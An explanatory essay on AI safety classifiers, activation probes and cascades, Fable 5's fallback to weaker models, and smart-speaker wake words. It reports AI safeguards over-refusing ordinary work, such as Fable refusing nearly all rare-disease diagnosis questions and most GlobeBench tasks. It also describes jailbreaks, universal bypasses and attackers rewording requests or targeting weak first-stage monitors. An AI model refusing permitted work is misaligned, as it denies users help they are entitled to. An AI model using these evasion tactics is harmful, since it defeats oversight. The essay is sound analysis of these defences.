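In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that Anthropic had built to stop jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first, from the previous generation, has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The second replaces them with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The third is a two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers, both language models. The fourth, the production system, uses a probe for the first screening.

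| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

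In the two-stage cascade, the first model is about a third the size of the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If one run of the second model uses 1 unit of compute, the first model adds 0.333 units to every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1. The first model therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.433-unit total, which matches the reported share. Even if the first model escalated nothing, compute use would fall by only 23%.

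Reducing the compute used by the first stage saved much more. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls from 0.433 to 0.055, a factor of about eight, which again agrees with the table. Only part of the earlier saving in the table, from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade, came from the cascade itself. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage classifier with a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade.

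Anthropic announced that the new system refused 87% less often than the original classifiers, which had refused 0.38% of traffic. But the reduction is just under a third when compared with the last-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it, although the researchers measured the rates at different times.

The red-team results also call for caution. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final system had the lowest rate of these, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 on average, so the result is weak evidence that the final system is more robust. The test conditions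 also changed, because Anthropic raised the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

The most worrying result is a universal jailbreak, which gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four for the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The bounty programme found none for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported in May that a well-resourced attacker could get past Anthropic's deployed classifiers while keeping nearly all of the model's ability.

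### Mixing the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, its own score still counts. The final system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system refuses when the result is above zero. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the result is −0.7 and the exchange continues. If the classifier's logit is only −1, the result is 0.65 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. If the probe's logit is 6, the classifier's must be below −7.3 to prevent a refusal.

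Averaging two classifiers' scores helps if they make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 were less correlated than the scores of two such language-model classifiers, even though the probe and the classifiers learned from the same data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone, while combining the two language-model classifiers brought only a modest improvement. A cascade that ran the Haiku classifier only when the probe escalated an exchange, and then averaged their logits, was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are,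 but equal weights did almost as well.

It is less clear how well probes resist direct attacks. Anthropic argues that an attacker can more easily trick a model's output than manipulate its internal activations. A year earlier, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cautioned that a probe might be easier to defeat than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. The red-teaming of the final system tested the probe and classifier together, so it does not show which is harder to fool.

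### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to separate from legitimate work because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from a single layer in the middle of the model. The probe they used in most of their experiments is more complex than Anthropic's. It passes the activations through a small neural network, averages the results over windows of ten tokens using learned token weights, and takes the highest average as its score.

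The chosen threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates on several validation sets. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions. If we ignore the cybersecurity questions, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it reduces the miss rate by more than ten percentage points for each point it adds to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

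These weights apply to error rates. Because attacks are rare, a missed attack counts for more than a false positive, even though the miss rate has the lower weight. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless requests. One percentage point of false positives is then about 10,000 harmless requests, and ten points of misses is 100 attacks. The weights treat these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false positives. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it because it led to extremely high miss rates, despite producing fewer false positives.

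On the test sets, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models at the time, had a weighted error of 2.04% when instructed to classify the prompts. Both missed attacks at much higher rates than these averages. Each missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, and on attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, Flash missed 21% and the probe missed 42%. The probe did better than Flash on short harmless questions about cybersecurity, firing on 6.7% of them while Flash fired on 14.1%.

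The researchers then combined the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds, so that Flash classifies only the prompts whose probe scores fall between them. To find the thresholds, they started with Flash classifying every prompt, then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of its ranking. At each step they chose the end where avoiding a call to Flash added the least error. Sometimes this reduced the error, because the probe was right and Flash was wrong.

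At its best setting, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. It was certainly cheaper, but it may not be more accurate, because the error bars are wide and overlap. This is mainly because probes with the same design vary a lot with the random seed used in training. The researchers trained 100 versions of each probe and kept the one that did best in validation, and another 100 might have produced a better or worse one. They also chose the cascade's best setting using the test data. They report the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

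### Passing on only the uncertain cases

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, they averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models that used a million times as much compute.

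At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither should make decisions that directly affect users. The probe looked much more useful as a first stage that can tolerate a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%.

One cascade ranks all cases by a probe's score and sends a fixed share of them, those ranked closest to the median, to a language model. It then averages the two scores for those cases and keeps the probe's score for the rest. When it passed on 40% of cases, the cascade matched a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model that examined every case. Adding a language model with only 1 billion parameters improved on the probe alone, even though that model did worse than the probe on its own. The cascade did not beat the strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B with written instructions,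 but it came close with a fraction of the compute.

This way of choosing cases relies on half the cases in each test set being high-stakes, which puts the median score near the border between the two classes, where a probe is least certain. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the median request is plainly harmless. The 40% of requests nearest the median would rank between the 30th and 70th percentiles, while a good probe would place most of the harmful ones in the top 1%. Nearly all the requests sent to the language model would then be harmless, and the probe alone would decide most of the harmful ones. For real traffic, designers need to center the band of scores sent to the language model on the score at which the decision changes, as Google's two thresholds do.

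Single words caused some of the probe's errors. It classified a question about walking through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". Training the probe on examples from the setting where it would be used improved its results considerably. Even 32 examples helped, and with more the probe outperformed the best prompted language model.

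### Suspicious cases or uncertain ones

Anthropic's cascade escalates whatever looks bad, so its probe can never cause a refusal without a second check. The cascades of Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues escalate only what is uncertain, so a very high score is enough to cause a refusal. In both designs, anything with a low score passes without further checks.

Escalating the cases that a probe scores as suspicious relies on harmful cases rarely getting low scores and on the second stage recognising the probe's false positives. The probe's high scores don't have to be reliable. This fits Anthropic's results, in which the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Acting on the probe's score alone would have meant refusing more scientists.

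Escalating only uncertain inputs assumes that the probe is reliable at both ends of its score range, that it makes most of its mistakes in the middle, and that the second stage does better there. Google's results partly support this approach, because the probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks and the probe fired on fewer legitimate cybersecurity questions than Flash did. Sending every high-scoring input to Flash would have used more compute without clearly improving the decisions.

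An upper threshold saves little when harmful requests are rare, so whether to use one depends mostly on which of the two stages judges high-scoring cases better. Developers can measure this on recent traffic, and the better stage may differ between subjects. As alternatives to simple escalation, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested averaging the two stages' scores or letting the first stage sort cases into harmless, harmful and unsure.

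Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that a cascade could be slightly more accurate than its strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed more of that classifier's false positives than of its correct detections. They warned that this might not hold against attackers who target the weaker first stage. Mixing the two stages' scores does not protect against such attacks, because the second stage never runs if the first is fooled.

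Uncertainty can also serve as a trigger when the aim is to save money. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a smaller model operates a computer and a stronger one can take over. The system estimates uncertainty from the smaller model's activations as it chooses its next action, so the estimate requires no extra model call. In the experiments, checking during the task led to more successes than checking only at the start but cost more, and doing both showed no benefit.

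### How good probes can get

Wu and Wei asked whether developers can predict a probe's accuracy before they train it. They built six datasets of closely matched pairs, with up to a million labelled examples each, and trained probes on 20 open models. They measured error as 1 minus AUROC. With a million labels, the error of an Anthropic-style probe on true and false statements fell from 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. Across that family of models, the error was approximately

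E = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, so each doubling in size reduced the error by about 14%. In other families, the reduction ranged from 7% to 24%. A probe thus tends to improve when the model it guards gets larger, even though the probe itself remains a weighted sum.

Probes also needed fewer labels on larger models. The probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest to get halfway from guessing to its lowest possible error. The best type of probe also depends on the number of labels. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a simple probe that reads one layer at the last token was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the Anthropic-style probe was better with more. The prediction from the smaller models had been 9,300. A prediction like this is useful to a company that has to protect a new model quickly, because each new model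 needs a new probe.

One drawback of AUROC is that it averages over all possible thresholds, while a trigger that refuses requests has to work at a very low false-positive rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided it for that reason and compared classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss many harmful cases in that range, as the 43% in the high-stakes experiment illustrates.

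In several other results from the second half of 2026, probes scored close to separate guard models, which are language models trained to classify harmful text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested a larger, nonlinear probe with 12.6 million parameters. On a set of harmful and harmless replies, the probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.7%, while two guard models with 7 billion parameters scored 84.4% and 86.7%. The same probe scored 99.1% on another dataset, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of classifier. The best probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* had an average F1 of 87.3% on replies, compared with 86.0% for the best separate guard model, and added less than 0.5% overhead to running the main model.

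Probes can also improve if the guarded model first processes a question about the text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a short classification instruction after the user's message and applied the probe at the end of the instruction, which improved detection on datasets not used to train the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried a similar addition in 2025 and found it no better than a running average, so the benefit may depend on the task or on the kind of probe it replaces.

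Not all the new evidence favours probes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors of internal states had no advantage over the model's own behaviour when both produced the same rate of false alarms. Setting thresholds also remains difficult in practice. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a monitor that needs little more computation than Ant Group's probe and beat Qwen3Guard-Stream on 12 of 17 tests. On one of the other tests, it ranked replies about as well as Qwen3Guard-Stream but scored 3.2 points lower on F1, apparently because its threshold did not suit that dataset.

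## Triggers that switch users to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with a full set of classifiers, and gives selected organisations access to Mythos, which lacks some of them. Fable's classifiers extend the company's earlier work on jailbreaks, but they determine which model answers a customer, which ordinary customers notice.

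### One request, step by step

When someone on Claude's website sends Fable a request, classifiers check it along with everything else the model reads, including stored memories, attached files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user can therefore trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious, for example by asking why a program keeps crashing and attaching a log file from a computer that was attacked. Fable answers unless a classifier fires, in which case the system runs the same request on an Opus model and the user sees a notice that the model has changed.

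The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and the classifiers process it again. Anthropic suggests editing that request before switching back.

Software that uses the model through Anthropic's developer interface (API) gets a refusal instead, unless the developer has asked for a fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that developers have to ask for it on every request, because no setting covers a whole account. A retry button or a helper agent often builds its own requests, and if these don't ask for a fallback, users get refusals from one part of a product and fallbacks from the rest. When the developer has asked for a fallback and a classifier is triggered halfway through a reply, Opus continues from where Fable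 stopped.

| Where the request comes from | What happens when a classifier fires |
|---|---|
| Claude's own apps, default settings | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
| Claude's own apps, automatic switching off | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model |
| API, no fallback requested | The API returns a refusal |
| API, fallback requested | An Opus model answers |
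| Any of these, if Opus's own safeguards also fire | The user gets no answer |

The last row matters most in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of tools for screening genetic designs, asked Opus 4.8 to assess 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. The model declined to assess 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences.

At launch, every fallback went to Opus 4.8. Requests about attack techniques still go there, but biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5. A fallback protects people only if the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous, and weaker models keep improving. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable at long research tasks in biology, so Opus 5 answers such questions without a fallback. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it a biology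 trigger, which sends requests to Opus 5.

### What fires the trigger

Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying the model's abilities into a competing model), and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), are dangerous but also part of a security professional's ordinary work. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly help defenders. Benign uses include debugging, fixing known flaws and running a company's network. The company wants Fable's classifiers to block everything in the first two categories and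 nothing in the last, though they may block some benign requests by mistake. The classifiers allow many low-risk dual-use requests but block a large fraction of them, which provides most of the safety margin.

Anthropic wants Fable to find software flaws that other companies' widely available models can also find, but not those that only Fable can. A classifier can hardly tell from the request which kind of flaw Fable would find, because in both cases the user may just ask it to search some code for flaws.

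Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a second reason for the safety margin, besides reducing misses. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifiers, so if the classifiers already block a wide band of harmless requests, these jailbreaks unlock only some of those. Anthropic put a bypass reported in June in this group, but still trained another classifier to block it, which also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. The argument assumes that a bypass makes a request look only slightly safer. If an attacker finds wording that makes a harmful request look plainly harmless to the classifiers, the margin won't stop it.

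### The August biology update

On 6 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable's very broad biology classifier with a more selective one in its own apps and on its developer platform. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that define what it should catch, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally fired on harmful requests and on research with both harmful and harmless uses. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

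If the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, the new one would cause about 150 on the same traffic. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 850 of the original 1,000 were unnecessary under Anthropic's revised rules, and the old classifier's precision was at most 15%. But if the new classifier should have caught some of those 850, part of the drop came from extra misses. Anthropic announced the drop without a miss rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from fewer false alarms.

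Anthropic has released a little more about misses in cybersecurity. At launch, it reported that Fable complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that Fable resists casual misuse, but weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because each test was a single request and Anthropic did not give the number of tests.

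The update helped patients, students and clinicians most, because Fable now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still switch users to a weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

### What outsiders measured

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Several research groups have since found much higher rates on some kinds of work.

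The most extreme result comes from medicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested the model in July, before the biology update. Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions that listed the symptoms of a patient with a rare disease and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of them. Fable also refused 17.4% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 20.0% of questions about research abstracts, but none in two sets about radiology images. The refused exam questions were mostly about basic science, not about treating patients.

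Rewording the rare-disease prompt helped little. When the researchers removed a sentence that described the model as a clinical support system and retried the 1,115 refused items, Fable still refused 1,011. It refused 99.7% of the items from a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% from a collection where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper reports these percentages as results for the original prompt, but they correspond to the 1,011 refusals in the second run.

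Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that none of their 1,945 refusals across all the sets led to an answer from Opus 4.8. This was probably because they used the API, where refusal is the default. They also thought the refused questions did not resemble the virus-design work Anthropic had warned about. But Anthropic had said at launch that Fable would fall back to a weaker model for most biology and chemistry requests, so the rare-disease result is what a deliberately broad trigger would produce.

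The cybersecurity trigger is harder to defend because it has fired on material with no visible connection to hacking. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested whether models could work out the hidden rule that turned one short string of zeros and ones into another. Fable 5 refused 16% of these puzzles as cyber content.

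*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that the later Fable 5.1 refused 44% of prompts containing forty digits separated by spaces, but none when the same digits had no spaces. The classifier may have mistaken the spaced digits for encoded data, but outsiders can't see why it fired. The researchers ran four sets of prompts in November as a re-check and got no refusals.

*GlobeBench* (2026) measured the cyber trigger on a larger scale. In its 1,632 tasks, a model must predict how a database, a command line, a game or some other environment will respond to an action. Fable 5 refused 80.2% of them. Only four of the twenty models in the study refused any tasks. All four were Claude models, and 99.4% of their refusals cited cyber content. Many of the tasks involve commands, permissions and failed attempts to open files, which appear both in records of real attacks and in the daily work of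 system administrators. Anthropic lists general IT administration as a benign use.

In ordinary coding, the rates are lower but still well above 5%. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 801 trials of Fable 5 as a coding agent with the fallback switched on. Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6% of the trials, compared with the 20.9% Anthropic reports for the same benchmark. In 12.9% of all trials, Opus did the entire job.

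### Why both kinds of figure can be right

A low overall rate says little about any one group of users. The following counts are invented.

| Users | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biologists | 20,000 | 99% | 19,800 |
| Security professionals | 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4.4% | 44,300 |

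Here the company can truthfully report a rate below 5%, although Fable is nearly useless to biologists and unreliable for security work. The overall rate can also fall because poorly served users leave. If all the biologists left, it would drop to 2.5% (24,500 of 980,000 sessions) without any change to the classifiers.

Longer sessions are also more likely to include a mistaken fallback. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of firing the trigger by mistake, a session of five requests has a 0.5% chance of at least one such fallback, and a session of fifty has a 4.9% chance. Coding agents send many requests and read many files for each task, which probably explains part of the difference between the launch figure and the one in *Permission Denied*. A more useful report would give the rate per request for each kind of work and the share of users who regularly encounter a fallback.

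### Later versions

Anthropic has narrowed the triggers since launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the release of Fable 5.1 came with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

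*GlobeBench* supports the direction of the change. Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% of the benchmark's tasks, about half the share that Fable 5 refused. The improvement was uneven across task types. Fable 5.1 still refused 374 of 526 coding tasks, compared with 11 of 334 games.

Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to fire than Opus 5's. On *GlobeBench*, however, Opus 5 refused 64.0% of the tasks, well above Fable 5.1's rate. Anthropic was presumably describing its own mix of traffic, and the order can reverse on unusual material.

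Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still routes many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Telling users, or not

At launch, Anthropic promised to inform users of every fallback in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. But it did not tell users when Fable limited its help with developing frontier language models. AI researchers objected, including some safety experts who usually side with the company. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic would make these restrictions visible too. A spokesperson apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

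One argument for switching users without notice is that notices help attackers. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt failed and can reword the request until no notice appears. Without notices, the attacker can't easily tell whether a poor answer comes from a restriction or from the limits of the model.

Anthropic's prices reflect this concern. In June, it did not charge for the input of a request that a classifier blocked before the reply began. By September, it charged for such requests if a biology, distillation or model-development classifier had blocked them, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. It kept them free if a cybersecurity classifier had blocked them, and said this was because false positives were rarest in the other three areas.

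Switching users to a weaker model without telling them harms honest users in the same way that it hinders attackers. An engineer who gets a weak answer may abandon a good idea, and a scientist who compares models may publish a wrong result. Neither will report the false positive, so the company loses complaints it needs to improve the classifier. These harms might be acceptable to keep someone from making a pathogen, but they are harder to justify for help with training software, where a single missed request is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

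Developers can overlook even an announced fallback. When the API streams a reply and a classifier fires before the first word, the stream begins with Opus's answer. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to check the usage record, which lists the models that processed each request. A company that records only the model it requested will attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

### OpenAI's path

OpenAI first uses a topic classifier to detect requests about biology. A reasoning monitor, which is a language model that reasons about the content before giving a verdict, then decides whether those requests are dangerous. For biologists, this is a large improvement on Fable's launch design. A question about cells triggers the first classifier in both systems, but at Anthropic that was enough to switch the user to a weaker model.

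Anthropic has since moved closer to this arrangement. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the activations of Opus 5 on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output. The two arrangements differ in what the first tier detects. A probe trained to detect harmful requests escalates less traffic than a topic classifier, but it can miss disguised harmful requests.

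In cybersecurity, OpenAI has also used triggers that act on whole accounts. With the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it moved accounts that looked suspicious to a less capable model. It stopped doing this for cyber uses with GPT-5.4. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can take the milder step of making the model more cautious for flagged users without replacing it.

Judging an account has a statistical advantage over judging a single request, because a series of suspicious requests is much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. A user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so acting on a single flag would downgrade most regular customers. If the company waits for five flags, the chance of downgrading that user falls to about 0.3%. A user who sends 20 harmful requests will still almost certainly reach five flags if the classifier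 has 90% recall.

The calculation wrongly assumes that false positives fall on users at random. A penetration tester may be flagged on every second request and reach five flags within a morning. The account trigger then downgrades all of that person's work, including requests that no classifier would have flagged. Fable's fallback affects only one conversation, and the user can leave it by starting another. A determined attacker can also escape an account trigger by opening a new account. Making the same model more cautious limits the damage from a wrong flag, because the user keeps the model's full ability for unrelated work. However, this approach relies on the model itself to hold back.

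### Fallback, refusal or verified identity

When a harmless request fires the trigger, a fallback is usually much better for the user than a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an example of each. On a test of graduate-level science questions, refusals cut Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The loss was small on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the diverted tasks had a pass rate of 17.6%. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

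Other results were similar. On the binary-string puzzles, Fable's accuracy was 0.89 alone and 0.92 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On the medical exam questions, Fable scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the whole set, so using it as a fallback would probably have recovered most of the accuracy lost to refusals.

The loss can be larger on the hardest problems, which are the reason to pay for the stronger model. Opus 4.8 ranked the correct diagnosis first on 27.4% of the rare-disease items, while Fable did so on 39.4% of the 104 items it answered after the rewording. Those 104 may have been easier than the rest, so the real difference is uncertain, but it could matter to a doctor with an undiagnosed patient.

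A fallback also lets a company set a wider safety margin, because each false positive inconveniences the user less. This helps at launch, when nobody knows how well the classifiers work, but it reduces the pressure to make them more precise. A malicious user also still gets a capable assistant, so only a refusal helps when the weaker model could do the same harm. Anthropic therefore uses both fallbacks and refusals on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Many flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are refused.

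Neither response solves the problem of dual use, because the legitimacy of a request often cannot be judged from its text. Anthropic acknowledges this for penetration testing, where legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and who has authorised it. It says Fable will block such work until the company can better limit access to people it can trust. At launch, CSO reported that the system had moved routine work by Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to Opus. The work involved incident response and detection, although Anthropic counts incident response as benign.

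Verified access lets vetted users work without some of the safeguards. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to the security partners who already had its predecessor, and planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards. It now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic recently expanded both, and invites organisations in either field to apply for Mythos. Access can be limited to one field. The planned biology version of Fable kept its cyber safeguards, so a verified virologist would still have been switched to a weaker model when asking about exploits.

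With verification, the errors are about who gets access rather than which requests are risky. The life sciences programme serves organisations, so a student, an independent researcher or a small clinic may be unable to join. Approval also takes time, and an approved organisation can still employ someone with bad intentions or lose control of its account. Companies also can't always check the relevant facts. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

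Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic from users who never fire a trigger, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. It promises not to train models on this data and logs all human access to it, but a hospital or law firm may still be unable to accept the retention.

Anthropic has responded to complaints by saying that it chose caution so that it could release the model sooner, and that it would narrow the triggers over time. The record since June supports the second claim for health questions and, less evenly, for coding. For professional biologists, Anthropic now offers verification more than better classifiers. This is probably the right priority, because a classifier can learn that a question about a blood test is harmless, but however well it is trained, it can't determine from the text of a question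 about a virus whether a laboratory is authorised.

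## Wake words and what accidental activations show

Outsiders can test a wake word far more thoroughly than they can test the classifiers on a language model, because they can buy the speaker, play it hundreds of hours of television and record every time its light comes on. Two research teams did this in 2019 and 2020. They counted the false activations and worked out how much sound a speaker had already sent to its maker by the time a second check rejected the activation.

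### From microphone to answer

The small detector that listens all the time on an iPhone produces a new score about every hundredth of a second. Apple gives the rule for updating it:

F(i, t) = max[F(i, t − 1) + s(i), F(i − 1, t − 1) + m(i − 1)] + q(i, t)

Here i is a position in the phrase "Hey Siri", such as the middle of the "s", and t is a moment in time. The term q(i, t) is the neural network's estimate of how well the sound at that moment fits that position. The maximum takes the better of two explanations: the speaker is still making the same sound, or has just moved on from the previous one. The terms s and m adjust the score for staying and moving on, based on how long each sound usually lasts. F at the last position is the score for the whole phrase. A slow speaker can therefore still get a high score, and so can someone who says "Hey, seriously", because most of the right sounds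 occur in the right order.

If the score passes the threshold, the main processor checks the same sound with a larger network. In the first phones that worked this way, both networks had five layers, with 32 units per layer in the first and 192 in the second. The phone then compares the voice with five phrases that the owner recorded during set-up. This excludes other people's "Hey Siri" and some similar-sounding phrases. In Apple's 2017 account, the sound then went to a server, where the main speech recogniser could overrule the phone. If it transcribed the phrase as "Hey Seriously", for example, the server sent a signal that put the phone back to sleep.

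The Amazon Echo works similarly. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo and decrypted its traffic. The Echo's wake-word model is smaller than 2 MB but uses about half of the processor's time. The model scores each sound from 0 to 1. The speaker accepts any score above 0.57 as the wake word and classes scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses, for which it sends no audio. During music or a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because the speaker's own sound makes the wake word harder to detect. *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, by Sigtia, Clark and colleagues, names loud playback by the device itself as one of the main difficulties for smart speakers.

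Once the Echo accepts a sound as its wake word, its light comes on and it starts streaming audio to Amazon, marking where in the stream the wake word should be. Amazon's servers then check for the wake word themselves. If they confirm it, they transcribe the request and send back a spoken answer. Amazon added this check in May 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also ran one.

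Amazon has a separate filter for advertisements that contain the wake word. The Echo compares the sound with about 50 stored acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current Amazon commercials, and the servers compare it with a larger set. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, the servers can detect the same sound coming from many homes at once, which a single speaker could not do, and they stop those speakers from responding.

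### Errors per second and errors per day

Suppose a detector fires by mistake in one of every 10,000 seconds in which nobody says the wake word. It is right 99.99% of the time, but a day has 86,400 seconds, so it fires by mistake about 8.6 times a day. To do so only once a week, which is about the lowest rate Apple tries to measure, it could be wrong in only one of every 604,800 seconds.

Suppose also that the household says the wake word 20 times a day and the detector catches 98% of them. It then fires correctly 19.6 times a day and wrongly 8.6 times, so its precision is 69%. Suppose a second check then passes 97% of the correct activations and 2% of the false ones.

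| | Correct activations per day | False activations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 19.6 | 8.6 per day | 69% |
| Detector and second check | 19.0 | 1.2 per week | 99% |

The household now has to repeat itself about once a day, which most people would accept for so few false activations. But to keep false activations that low, the second check has to reject 98% of the sounds that the first wrongly accepts, and real second checks have often done much worse.

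Even one false activation a week per speaker adds up across many homes. Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. At one a week each, 100 million speakers would produce about 14 million false activations a day, although each household would rarely notice one.

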